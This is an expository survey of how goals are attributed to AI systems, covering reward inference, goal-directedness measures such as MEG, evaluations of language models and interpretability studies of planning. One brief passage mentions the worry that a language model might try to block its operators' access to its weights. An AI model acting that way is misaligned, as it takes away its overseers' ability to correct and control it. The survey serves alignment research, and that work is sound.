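The derivation starts from a problem that does not mention beliefs. An agent receives a sequence of observations and needs a policy that maximises its total reward. We can build an optimal policy from two parts, a result engineers call a separation principle. One part uses the history of observations and actions to calculate the probabilities of the world's hidden states, and the other chooses an action from those probabilities alone. The first part plays the role of beliefs, and the second plays the role of desires because only it depends on the reward.

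In a heating system, for example, a change in electricity prices would affect only the rule for running the heater, and a new sensor would affect only the calculation of whether the room is cold. The division works for any reward that depends on the hidden state and the action. For a goal like succeeding at least once, the hidden state must also include whether success has already occurred. Otherwise, the agent in the example with situations X and Y could not choose correctly from its beliefs alone.

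The separation principle shows that an optimal policy can have this form, but not that every system with that policy does. A table that lists the right action for every possible history would behave identically and contain no separate beliefs. The derivation also takes the reward as given, so it explains why we can separate desires from beliefs better than it explains where desires come from. It also doesn't show how an observer could infer the reward from a policy.

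### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work backwards in this way, by inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot settle the answer. They are mainly concerned with people, but their proofs apply to any policy. They use the word planner for whatever turns a reward function R into a policy π, including all the agent's biases and mistakes. The argument has five premises:

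1. Watching an agent can reveal at most its complete policy, π.
2. An explanation of π in terms of a goal consists of a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π.
3. For every reward function, some planner produces π.
4. If we assume that the planner is perfectly rational, many reward functions still fit, including a constant one.
5. If we prefer simpler explanations, the simplest ones include absurd ones, and a sensible explanation is about as simple as its opposite.

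It follows that we cannot infer the goal without assuming something more than rationality or simplicity.

The third premise is easy to prove, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the policy π. In a more familiar case, a program that loses most of its chess games may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. A constant reward function is always among them, because if every outcome is worth the same, no action is better than any other. It therefore fits any behaviour and can't explain why a system acts one way rather than another.

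To prove the fifth premise, Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Running a planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no pair of the two can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this limit, because we can construct them directly from the policy:

- The reward is always 0, and the planner produces π whatever the reward.
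- The reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Reversing a sensible pair of planner and reward function also adds very little complexity. If we multiply the reward function by −1 and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it is given, the behaviour stays the same. For example, we could describe a player who wants to win and plays well as one who wants to lose but always chooses moves that work against that goal.

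"Close" and "very little" here mean within a fixed amount that depends on the programming language. We could invent a language in which our favourite explanation is a single symbol, so the result holds only for reasonable languages, and there is no generally accepted definition of "reasonable".

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, exactly how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why it affects what she will pay for wine less. The conjecture seems less certain for artificial systems, which may have simpler biases. But the sensible account could at best be as simple as the absurd ones, so simplicity would still not be a reason to prefer it.

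This also limits how useful Dennett's criterion is for attributing goals. If a policy has a short description, the absurd pairs do too, and all of these descriptions may be much shorter than a full record of the behaviour. Dennett could reply that nobody can find the shortest program for a complicated system, and that attributing a sensible goal is often the shortest description people can find and use. That is a good reason to attribute goals, but his criterion was not supposed to depend on what anyone can find.

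### What would narrow the choice

Requiring a policy π to be uniquely optimal excludes the constant utility function, but every deterministic system still meets this condition, because a reward for doing whatever π does makes π uniquely optimal. A stronger condition would allow only goals about outcomes, such as the final position in a chess game, and not goals about the system's own actions. This excludes the reward for doing whatever π does, as long as the outcome doesn't include the moves that led to it. If we count the whole sequence of moves as an outcome, "play exactly these moves" becomes a goal again. So whether a goal attribution is trivial depends partly on the level of abstraction at which we describe outcomes.

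If the agent is rational, observing it in many environments helps identify its goal. Suppose a robot always moves to the right-hand end of a corridor, which has a door and a lamp. If we move the lamp to the other end and the robot still goes right, it is probably not after the lamp. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that observing optimal behaviour in a sufficiently wide range of environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity. They also note that some of the remaining differences are harmless, since doubling all rewards or adding the same amount to each does not change what the agent prefers. We would still have to exclude the constant utility function separately, because it fits every policy in every environment.

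More environments do not help in the same way if the agent may be irrational. We can treat all the environments as one large environment with a single policy. For every reward function, some planner still produces this policy, and the reversed explanation still fits.

The remaining option is to assume something about the planner or the reward that we have not learned from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A common one is that agents are noisily rational, choosing each action with a probability proportional to e^value, so that an option worth 1 point more is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. This allows for occasional mistakes but not systematic ones. Suppose a woman would rather save her money but buys a snack at the till ten days in a row because it is in front of her. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will calculate that these purchases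 are about 22,000 times as likely if she values the snack 1 point more than saving than if she values it 1 point less.

An AI system can do harm if it infers the wrong goal from a person's behaviour and acts on it. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the system follows, its shortfall under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour is at least half the largest possible. They compare the difficulty to Hume's claim that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison suits a system that has to decide what to do for someone, but it fits less well when we only want to explain behaviour, since explaining behaviour by a goal does not commit us to promoting that goal.

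People evidently make assumptions of this kind, because they often, but not always, agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. In studies that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles. These shared assumptions also come mostly from dealing with other people, so they may be less reliable for a language model, whose systematic mistakes may differ from ours.

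## Goal-directedness as a matter of degree

Most frameworks for attributing goals give a yes-or-no answer, because a policy is either optimal for a goal or not. Hardly any real system is optimal for an interesting goal. A mouse that turns towards a piece of cheese four times in five would not qualify, even though the cheese's location helps predict its next turn. Several researchers have therefore tried to measure how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour.

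### Agents and devices

One way to assess how goal-directed a system is would be to compare explanations of its behaviour that mention goals with explanations that do not. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a system as an agent when it derives the system's behaviour from a goal, and as a device when it uses rules that turn inputs directly into outputs. Any system can be described in both ways, but usually one works better. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is a short and useful explanation of the program's moves. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "turn on the heating when it is cold" is about as simple as "keep the room warm".

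An observer who starts out undecided can apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the agents the observer considers, and D is the same average over devices.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent had one of the balloons as its goal and took a shortest path to it, apart from random mistakes. Each device chose its next move based on its last move and what was directly in front of it. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves, so there are nearly 300 trillion deterministic devices.

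| What the object did | Better description | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 |
| Reached a distant balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

The inefficient route is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one because the distant balloon was hard to reach. In the last case, the object has a 92% probability of being a device, but "device" is not a good explanation of the random moves. It predicted them only slightly better than the other description did, and neither predicted them well.

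The result also depends on which agents the observer considers. In another test, the object headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it, and went to another. The device description was far better if each agent had to keep a single goal, but the agent description was far better once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally.

The judgement also depends on how the observer weighs simplicity. Suppose she gives each description a starting probability that depends only on the length of the shortest program for it. She can then rewrite any agent as a device by adding a general-purpose planner to its goal. Because the planner has a fixed length, the evidence for an agent over a device has a fixed upper limit, however long she watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting the time a program takes to run, or adapting the starting probabilities to the observer's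 knowledge and computing power. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective.

### The mouse and the cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares a goal with pure chance instead of with devices. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), uses a causal influence diagram, a causal model whose variables are sorted into decisions, utilities and everything else. In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, and the cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse's move is the decision, and its utility depends on whether it gets the cheese.

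The measure also needs a prediction of what a mouse that wants cheese would do. If the prediction were that it never makes a mistake, a single wrong turn would refute it. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and its level of success. For a single decision, these policies have the form

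π_β(d | s) = e^(βU(d, s)) / Σ_d′ e^(βU(d′, s))

where U(d, s) is the expected utility of choosing d in situation s. This is noisy rationality with an adjustable amount of noise. The choice is random when β is 0, and gets closer to perfect as β grows. When β is negative, the mouse tends to choose the worst option.

The score is

MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of options and E is the average over what the mouse actually does. It measures how much better the goal predicts the mouse's choices than a uniform guess does, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If there are several decisions, we add up the scores, and U also has to take account of later decisions.

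Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, and that getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best β is ln 2, because it gives a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The score is then

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always goes the right way scores 0.69, the maximum. A mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time scores just over a quarter of that. The score measures evidence, which builds up over repeated trips. If the mouse goes the right way on 16 trips out of 20, that record is about 47 times as likely under noisy pursuit of the cheese as under random choice. For 20 out of 20, the figure is about a million.

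MacDermott and colleagues prove several properties of the measure. Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, because halving β then gives the same predictions. If β were fixed at 1, the score would depend on the units of utility. For example, we would expect a mouse that wants cheese to go the right way 88% of the time, but 98% of the time if we doubled the utilities. The score is also 0 for anything the system cannot affect.

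The maximum score increases with the number of decisions. If the 80% mouse makes ten separate such choices, its total is 1.9, more than the 0.69 for one perfect choice. Scores are therefore comparable only between systems that face the same decisions. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could give such a mouse a negative score instead, but they keep the simpler version.

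MEG does not distinguish a goal from a reflex. A toy mouse with a smell sensor wired directly to its wheels would get the maximum score of 0.69 if it always turned towards the cheese. Orseau and colleagues would compare the explanations "it wants cheese" and "it turns towards the smell", and might find little difference between them. Their method works better here, but the observer must decide which devices to consider.

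### Scoring an unknown goal

An observer who doesn't know the system's goal can calculate the score for every utility function in some class and take the highest. If utility depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are three cases to consider: the mouse wants the cheese, avoids it, or is indifferent. The class must not include utility functions that reward the system's own actions, since these trivially give every deterministic policy the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would reveal little.

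They tested both versions in a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without falling off the cliff along the top edge, while wind sometimes blows it one square too far upwards. In the first experiment, the agent followed the best policy but made some of its moves at random, from 10% to 90% of them. As this proportion rose, the score for the real goal fell towards 0. So did the highest score for any utility function that a small neural network could represent.

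The second experiment made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four. The agent always followed the best policy, but its score for the real goal fell because more policies now did well, which made success weaker evidence. The highest score for any goal stayed high, but it belonged to a narrower goal than the real one. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its moves better.

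A similar problem arises with means and ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, its goal-directedness score is at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. For example, if such a system is goal-directed about next week, it must also be goal-directed about tomorrow. An observer who cannot wait a week can therefore learn something from the score for tomorrow, but she cannot tell from the scores which of the two outcomes the system ultimately cares about.

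### Trying and being able

A wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water usually dies there. We would say it flew in because it wanted sugar, but "it wants to be in the trap" predicts its behaviour better.

Suppose a wasp chooses the trap over a flower nine times in ten, but can bring sugar home only from the flower. Its MEG score is 0.37 for the goal of being in the trap. Its score for bringing sugar home is also 0.37, but only because β is negative, as though the wasp were trying not to bring any home. As with the snacks at the till, a systematic mistake counts as a preference under noisy rationality.

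We could instead attribute to the wasp a false belief that it can fly out of the trap. The goal of getting sugar then predicts its behaviour well. But if we may attribute any belief we like, we can make almost any goal fit the behaviour, so we need independent evidence of what the wasp can work out.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, get such evidence by testing abilities separately. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

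GD = (R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of random actions, and R\* is the result we would expect if the model made full use of its abilities. For example, suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks. Random choice gives 15 cm on average, and two models both average 16 cm. If the first model can measure blocks well enough to average 17 cm, its score is ½. If the second measures so badly that 16 cm is the best we could expect, its score is 1.

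In the experiments, blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a typical error of 10%, though a model could take as many measurements as it liked. There were four tasks:

- build the tallest tower from two blocks of unknown height
- divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible, without having to build them
- make such a division and then build the towers, despite random errors and irrelevant text
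- do all of this with blocks of unknown height

To estimate R\*, Everitt and colleagues tested each model on the separate steps of a task, such as measuring one block or comparing two arrangements. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the whole task using the errors the model had made on those steps. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and each number of blocks from three to five.

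Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. All of them took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without doing so. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers when told what to build, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest scores. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring, but the difference was too small to be certain.

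The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on a test of persistence, in which a tower of 15 blocks collapsed and the model could choose whether to rebuild it. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do.

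The method assumes that a small task needs less goal-directedness than a large one. If a model showed the same lack of goal-directedness on both, R\* would be too low and its score too high. The method also assumes that the model can combine the steps, since otherwise poor planning would be mistaken for a lack of goal-directedness. The logs mostly support this, although some models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Longer conversations can also make models less accurate, so Everitt and colleagues had the Gemini models do the steps one after another in a single conversation. The models generally still did better than on the whole task.

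A low score may also reflect a competing goal. Companies may train models to give short answers and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block 20 times. The score therefore measures only pursuit of the goal in the instructions.

All eight models are now old, so we should not use these scores to judge current ones. The later paper *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that consistent failure may show a lack of ability rather than the absence of a goal. It therefore tested a language model agent's abilities first and then changed the agent's surroundings. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that required it to achieve something else first. But harder tasks affected its behaviour, and so did irrelevant objects that looked like goals. An ideal agent would ignore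 such objects, so this agent's pursuit of the goal was real but not very robust.

### Missing cheese and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that none of these measures can be objective. Some of their objections use variations on the mouse example. If there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so we cannot distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. They conclude that the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

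This does not seem right, since MEG is 0 in such cases. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score when there is no cheese, so all behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. That is true, but a score of 0 only means that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal. We cannot find out whether a mouse likes cheese by watching it in a grid without any, so it is a virtue of MEG that it gives a score of 0 there.

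In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the verdict depends on how we model the situation. If both moves have the same utility, the score is 0 even if we count them as leading to different states. It can be above 0 only if we also consider goals that distinguish between those states, such as falling in from the left. So the choice of variables matters here because we have asked about a different goal.

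Their objection about granularity is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. We can rule out some of these goals by changing the surroundings, such as replacing the cheese with bread. But we can always describe the remaining goals in more detail, so no finite set of experiments will leave only one. We therefore always attribute goals at some level of detail, and we can expect an attribution to be reliable only for differences we have tested.

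Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that choose at the same time, each observing the other's choice. Each choice then depends on the other, creating a loop, which causal influence diagrams do not allow. The loop seems to come from the example's setup, and it disappears if we divide the scene into moments, since neither mouse can react to a choice before the other has made it.

Goal-directedness is harder to measure when two mice compete for the same cheese, because one may be bluffing. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell or may be trying to mislead its rival. We can still score one mouse's goal-directedness by treating the other as part of its surroundings, provided we know how the other behaves. But the score may change when the other mouse changes its strategy, as competitors often do. Some methods work out both strategies together, but the computation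 they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

### Relative to a model

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these measures show only how well a system fits a particular model, not an underlying property of the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion about agency in general. They start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system meets any of these conditions requires a choice that the system itself does not determine. They call a set of such choices a reference frame.

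We have to choose a principle that excludes trivial goals, such as a rock's supposed wish to roll downhill. We also have to choose what counts as a change in behaviour when we judge whether a system is adaptive. A board-game program that always makes the same move in the same position is adaptive if any response to the board counts, but not if its rule for choosing moves has to change.

However, a measurement can be relative to a frame and still be objective. A passenger walking forward on a train travelling at 100 km/h might be moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Similarly, the 80% mouse scores 0.19 for getting the cheese and 0 for ending up on the left, since it goes left half the time whatever we know about its wishes. Anyone who correctly calculates the score from the same diagram, utility function and policy will get the same result.

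Physicists have rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and some physical quantities are the same in every frame, but nobody has comparable rules for agency. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither defined a reference frame mathematically nor proved their claim. MEG does stay the same when we change the units of utility, but units are a very small part of what can vary between frames.

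Abel and colleagues also describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, which seems too strong. They suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, and if so, some frames are better than others. The purpose of a measurement can settle the choice too. For example, Rajcic and Søgaard mention the worry that a language model might try to block its operators' access to its weights, and someone investigating this already knows which outcome to use.

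The sceptics are right that "This model is 0.7 goal-directed" has no definite meaning without a frame, that is, the goal, decisions and alternatives the number refers to. Nor can we rank two systems by scores from different frames. We should therefore report the frame with the score, but we need not deny that the score describes the system. Rajcic and Søgaard are fairly close to this position themselves. They don't think the measures are misguided, but they ask researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions are appropriate. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic multi-agent simulations.

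### Behaviour in new conditions

Predicting behaviour in new conditions is a good test of a frame, but MEG measures only how well a goal predicts behaviour in the conditions we have observed. MacDermott and colleagues admit that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if one early difference leads them into different situations. Even if we know a system's goal exactly, we may be unable to predict what it will do in new conditions, because that also depends on its beliefs.

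Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much we can predict about a system under generous assumptions. They assume that the system always chooses what it believes will maximise a known utility, that it correctly predicts the effects of every decision in its present environment (its beliefs are "grounded"), and that we have seen the results of every decision there.

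In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Of every five patients, two have healthy blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for both of them, and treatment 0 works for one. Each treatment works for one of the other three. The AI therefore prefers treatment 1, which works for three patients in five, to treatment 0, which works for two.

Now suppose that all the patients take another drug that gives them healthy blood pressure. We know how the treatments work for the two patients whose blood pressure was already healthy, but nobody has seen how they would work for the other three. Treatment 1 might work for anywhere from two to all five of the patients, and treatment 0 for anywhere from one to four. The advantage of treatment 1 could therefore be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs that fit everything observed so far. Treatment 1 is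 the better choice under one set, and treatment 0 is the better choice under the other. We cannot tell which set the AI has, so we cannot predict its choice.

The prediction is possible when the new condition was already common. Suppose that nine of ten patients already had healthy blood pressure, and that treatment 1 worked for all nine of them and treatment 0 for three of them. With the extra drug, treatment 1 must work for at least nine of the ten patients, and treatment 0 can work for at most four. The AI will therefore choose treatment 1 whatever it believes about the tenth patient.

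Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this rule. Let z be the condition that somebody imposes, and Y = 1 a successful outcome. When the system has no further information about the case, we can rule out decision d\* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z, Y = 1) > P_d\*(z, Y = 1) + 1 − P_d\*(z)

where P_d gives the probabilities observed under decision d. The left side is the worst possible result of d in the new conditions, and the right side is the best possible result of d\*. In the first medical example, the left side is 0.4 for treatment 1 and the right side is 0.8 for treatment 0, so we cannot rule out treatment 0. In the second, they are 0.9 and 0.4.

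This is useful for safety because we may need to know only that a system will not make one particular dangerous decision. Bellot and colleagues also show that we cannot infer from behaviour alone whether a system regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

The "only if" part of the rule means that if the inequality fails for every d, some set of beliefs that fits all the observations would lead the system to choose d\*. Observing more patients with their ordinary blood pressure, or using a better method to analyse the observations, would therefore not remove these limits. We would have to see how the treatments work for patients who take the extra drug, or find out what the AI believes without relying on its choices.

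## Evidence for goals inside a system

Researchers can also look for a system's beliefs and goals in its internal activity, which could help when its behaviour fits more than one explanation. A robot mouse that wants cheese and one with a smell sensor wired to its wheels may make the same turns, but only the first needs to keep track of where the cheese is. When a system fails to reach a goal, its internal activity may show whether it was mistaken about its surroundings or was not trying.

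Suppose a robot usually drives to a lamp, and we think it does so by planning a route. In order of increasing strength, the internal evidence could be that:

1. a probe can decode the lamp's position, or the planned route, from the robot's internal activity
2. changing the activity that represents the lamp's position sends the robot to the new position
3. a complete model of the robot's beliefs, goal and plan correctly predicts the effects of interchange interventions on all its variables, alone and together.

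Decoding information from inside the robot is the weakest evidence of a goal because the robot may not use that information. For example, its camera image contains the lamp's position even if the robot ignores the lamp. If changing one variable changes the robot's behaviour, that variable matters, but others may matter too.

### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combined the behavioural tests mentioned earlier with probes. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. It received each grid as text and had to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes. When the researchers hid part of the grid, even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, backtracked needlessly and walked towards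 known dead ends, so the study used only fully visible grids.

A move counted as correct if it lay on a shortest route. The agent got 97% of its moves right in the smallest grids and 79% in the largest. Walls made more difference than grid size, since the agent got nearly every move right on open floors but only 67% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, had no significant effect.

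When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and went on to the goal. But when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. When one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. The study suggests that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with its instructions.

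The researchers then recorded the model's activity just before it began to reason about a move and just after it finished. They trained probes to predict from this activity whether a square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A non-linear probe got about 70% of squares right. On 11 × 11 grids it got 76%, compared with 39% for a linear one. The decoded maps were blurred, with several neighbouring squares marked as the goal, and they showed walls poorly. But the probe's best guess for the position of the agent or the goal was on average less than two steps off, even in the largest grids.

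A decoded map could help to show whether an agent failed because it had poor information or because it pursued its goal badly. If the goal is on the right but the agent's map puts it on the left, going left makes sense given what the agent believes.

| Grid | Moves correct on the real grid | Moves correct on the decoded map | Mistakes on the real grid that were correct on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
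| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 58% of the agent's mistakes would have been correct moves on the decoded map. The study concludes from this that a substantial fraction of the failures came from a poor map, not a lack of goal-directedness. That conclusion may be premature. The agent's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one, and most of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid, so the agent must have had information that the probe missed. A mistake can also be correct on an inaccurate map by chance, because there are only four possible moves and often two of them lead towards the goal. To find out how many of the failures the map explains, we would need to know how many of the mistakes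 would be correct on a randomly distorted map.

The researchers also tried to decode the next ten moves all at once. After the model reasoned, their best probe predicted the next move 66% of the time, compared with 42% before reasoning and 25% for random guessing. Longer plans were easier to decode before reasoning, but the probe still got the first five moves right only 7% of the time. Random guessing would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, but it is a weak baseline because routes often continue in the same direction for several steps. A larger probe was no better overall, which suggests that the probes were not solving the mazes themselves.

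The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. Reasoning therefore seems to shift the model's internal activity from the layout of the grid towards the next move. The text of the grid is still available to the model, so it hasn't necessarily lost the layout.

None of this shows that the model uses the decoded map or plan to choose its moves. In a preliminary test, the researchers took pairs of grids that required different moves because the agent or the goal was in a different place, and copied activity from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer did, but this test is much less specific, because replacing everything the model has computed from the text of the grid is almost the same as giving it the other grid, and replacing everything just before the answer is almost the same as replacing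 the answer. The researchers accept that the causal question remains open.

### Moving the cheese inside a network

Interventions have worked better on smaller networks. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was somewhere else, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others. Three distances, including the one between the cheese and the corner, predicted its choice in 82% of mazes, compared with 71% for always guessing the cheese. The network therefore seems to pursue different goals depending on the circumstances, rather than choosing between them at random.

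About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a grid of activations laid over the maze. In 11 of them, the activations were high where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues copied the activations in these 11 channels from one maze into another and checked the network's preferred move at the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the network mainly through the cheese's location, but they also carry other information.

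In another experiment, the researchers set one of 32,768 activations to a high value. This often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the cheese. However, it was hard to redirect the network far from its usual route to the corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

Mini and colleagues describe the goal as retargetable, but they may not have changed it. A network that still pursued cheese but represented it in the wrong place would behave the same way. They also found that an edit that weakened cheese-seeking often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. These results look more like changes of belief than of desire. To change the desire, the researchers would have to make the network pursue something else while it still represented the cheese in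 its real position.

Another edit came closer to this by making the network more likely to head for the corner. But if the edit adjusted the strength of a goal of reaching the corner, we would expect reversing it to make the network less likely to go there, and it did not.

### Plans in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A careless push can make a level impossible to solve, so planning helps. The network's designers gave it no explicit model of the game. The paper says that a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

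The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes did the same for the network's own movements. These probes had only 160 parameters and did far better than probes that saw the board instead of the network's activity, so they were probably reading a plan from the network rather than computing one. The decoded pushes mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the network seemed to replace routes that would not work. The plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving.

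To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a long route and a short one, which the network normally takes. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last of the network's three layers, the network took the long route and solved the level 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar strength. When the two routes were for a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. Interventions on boxes were less effective in the first layer, where they worked 56.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for random patterns.

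This is good evidence that the network acts on its plans. It is less direct evidence about the goal, because the researchers changed the route but not the goal of getting the boxes onto the targets. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a network of this kind makes its plans. Learned connections extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

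Researchers could test the goal itself by changing the network activity that represents a target's position, without changing the board, and checking whether the network's plans lead to the new position. If similar changes to the represented boxes and walls also had the predicted effects, alone and in combination, the whole goal-level model would pass the test. We might then call "it is trying to get the boxes onto the targets" a causal abstraction of the network.

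### Planning a rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers looked for features, patterns of activity that often represent a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them and activating a feature for "green" changed which last word was likely, but only when done at the line break.

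Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead, or the method may have missed the plans. They say the method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran similar tests on three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe just after it. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of its completions. The margin of error is wide because they used only five pairs of prompts. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B hardly ever switched unless the researchers replaced the activity at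 the rhyme word, so they apparently retrieve the rhyme from that word when it is needed. From the probes alone, all three models would have seemed to rely on a plan at the line break.

A model writing a rhyming line is planning if it uses the rhyme to choose earlier words, not just the last one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) therefore changed the model's features for the rhyme and checked whether the words in the middle of the line changed too. They changed more than random sampling would explain in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

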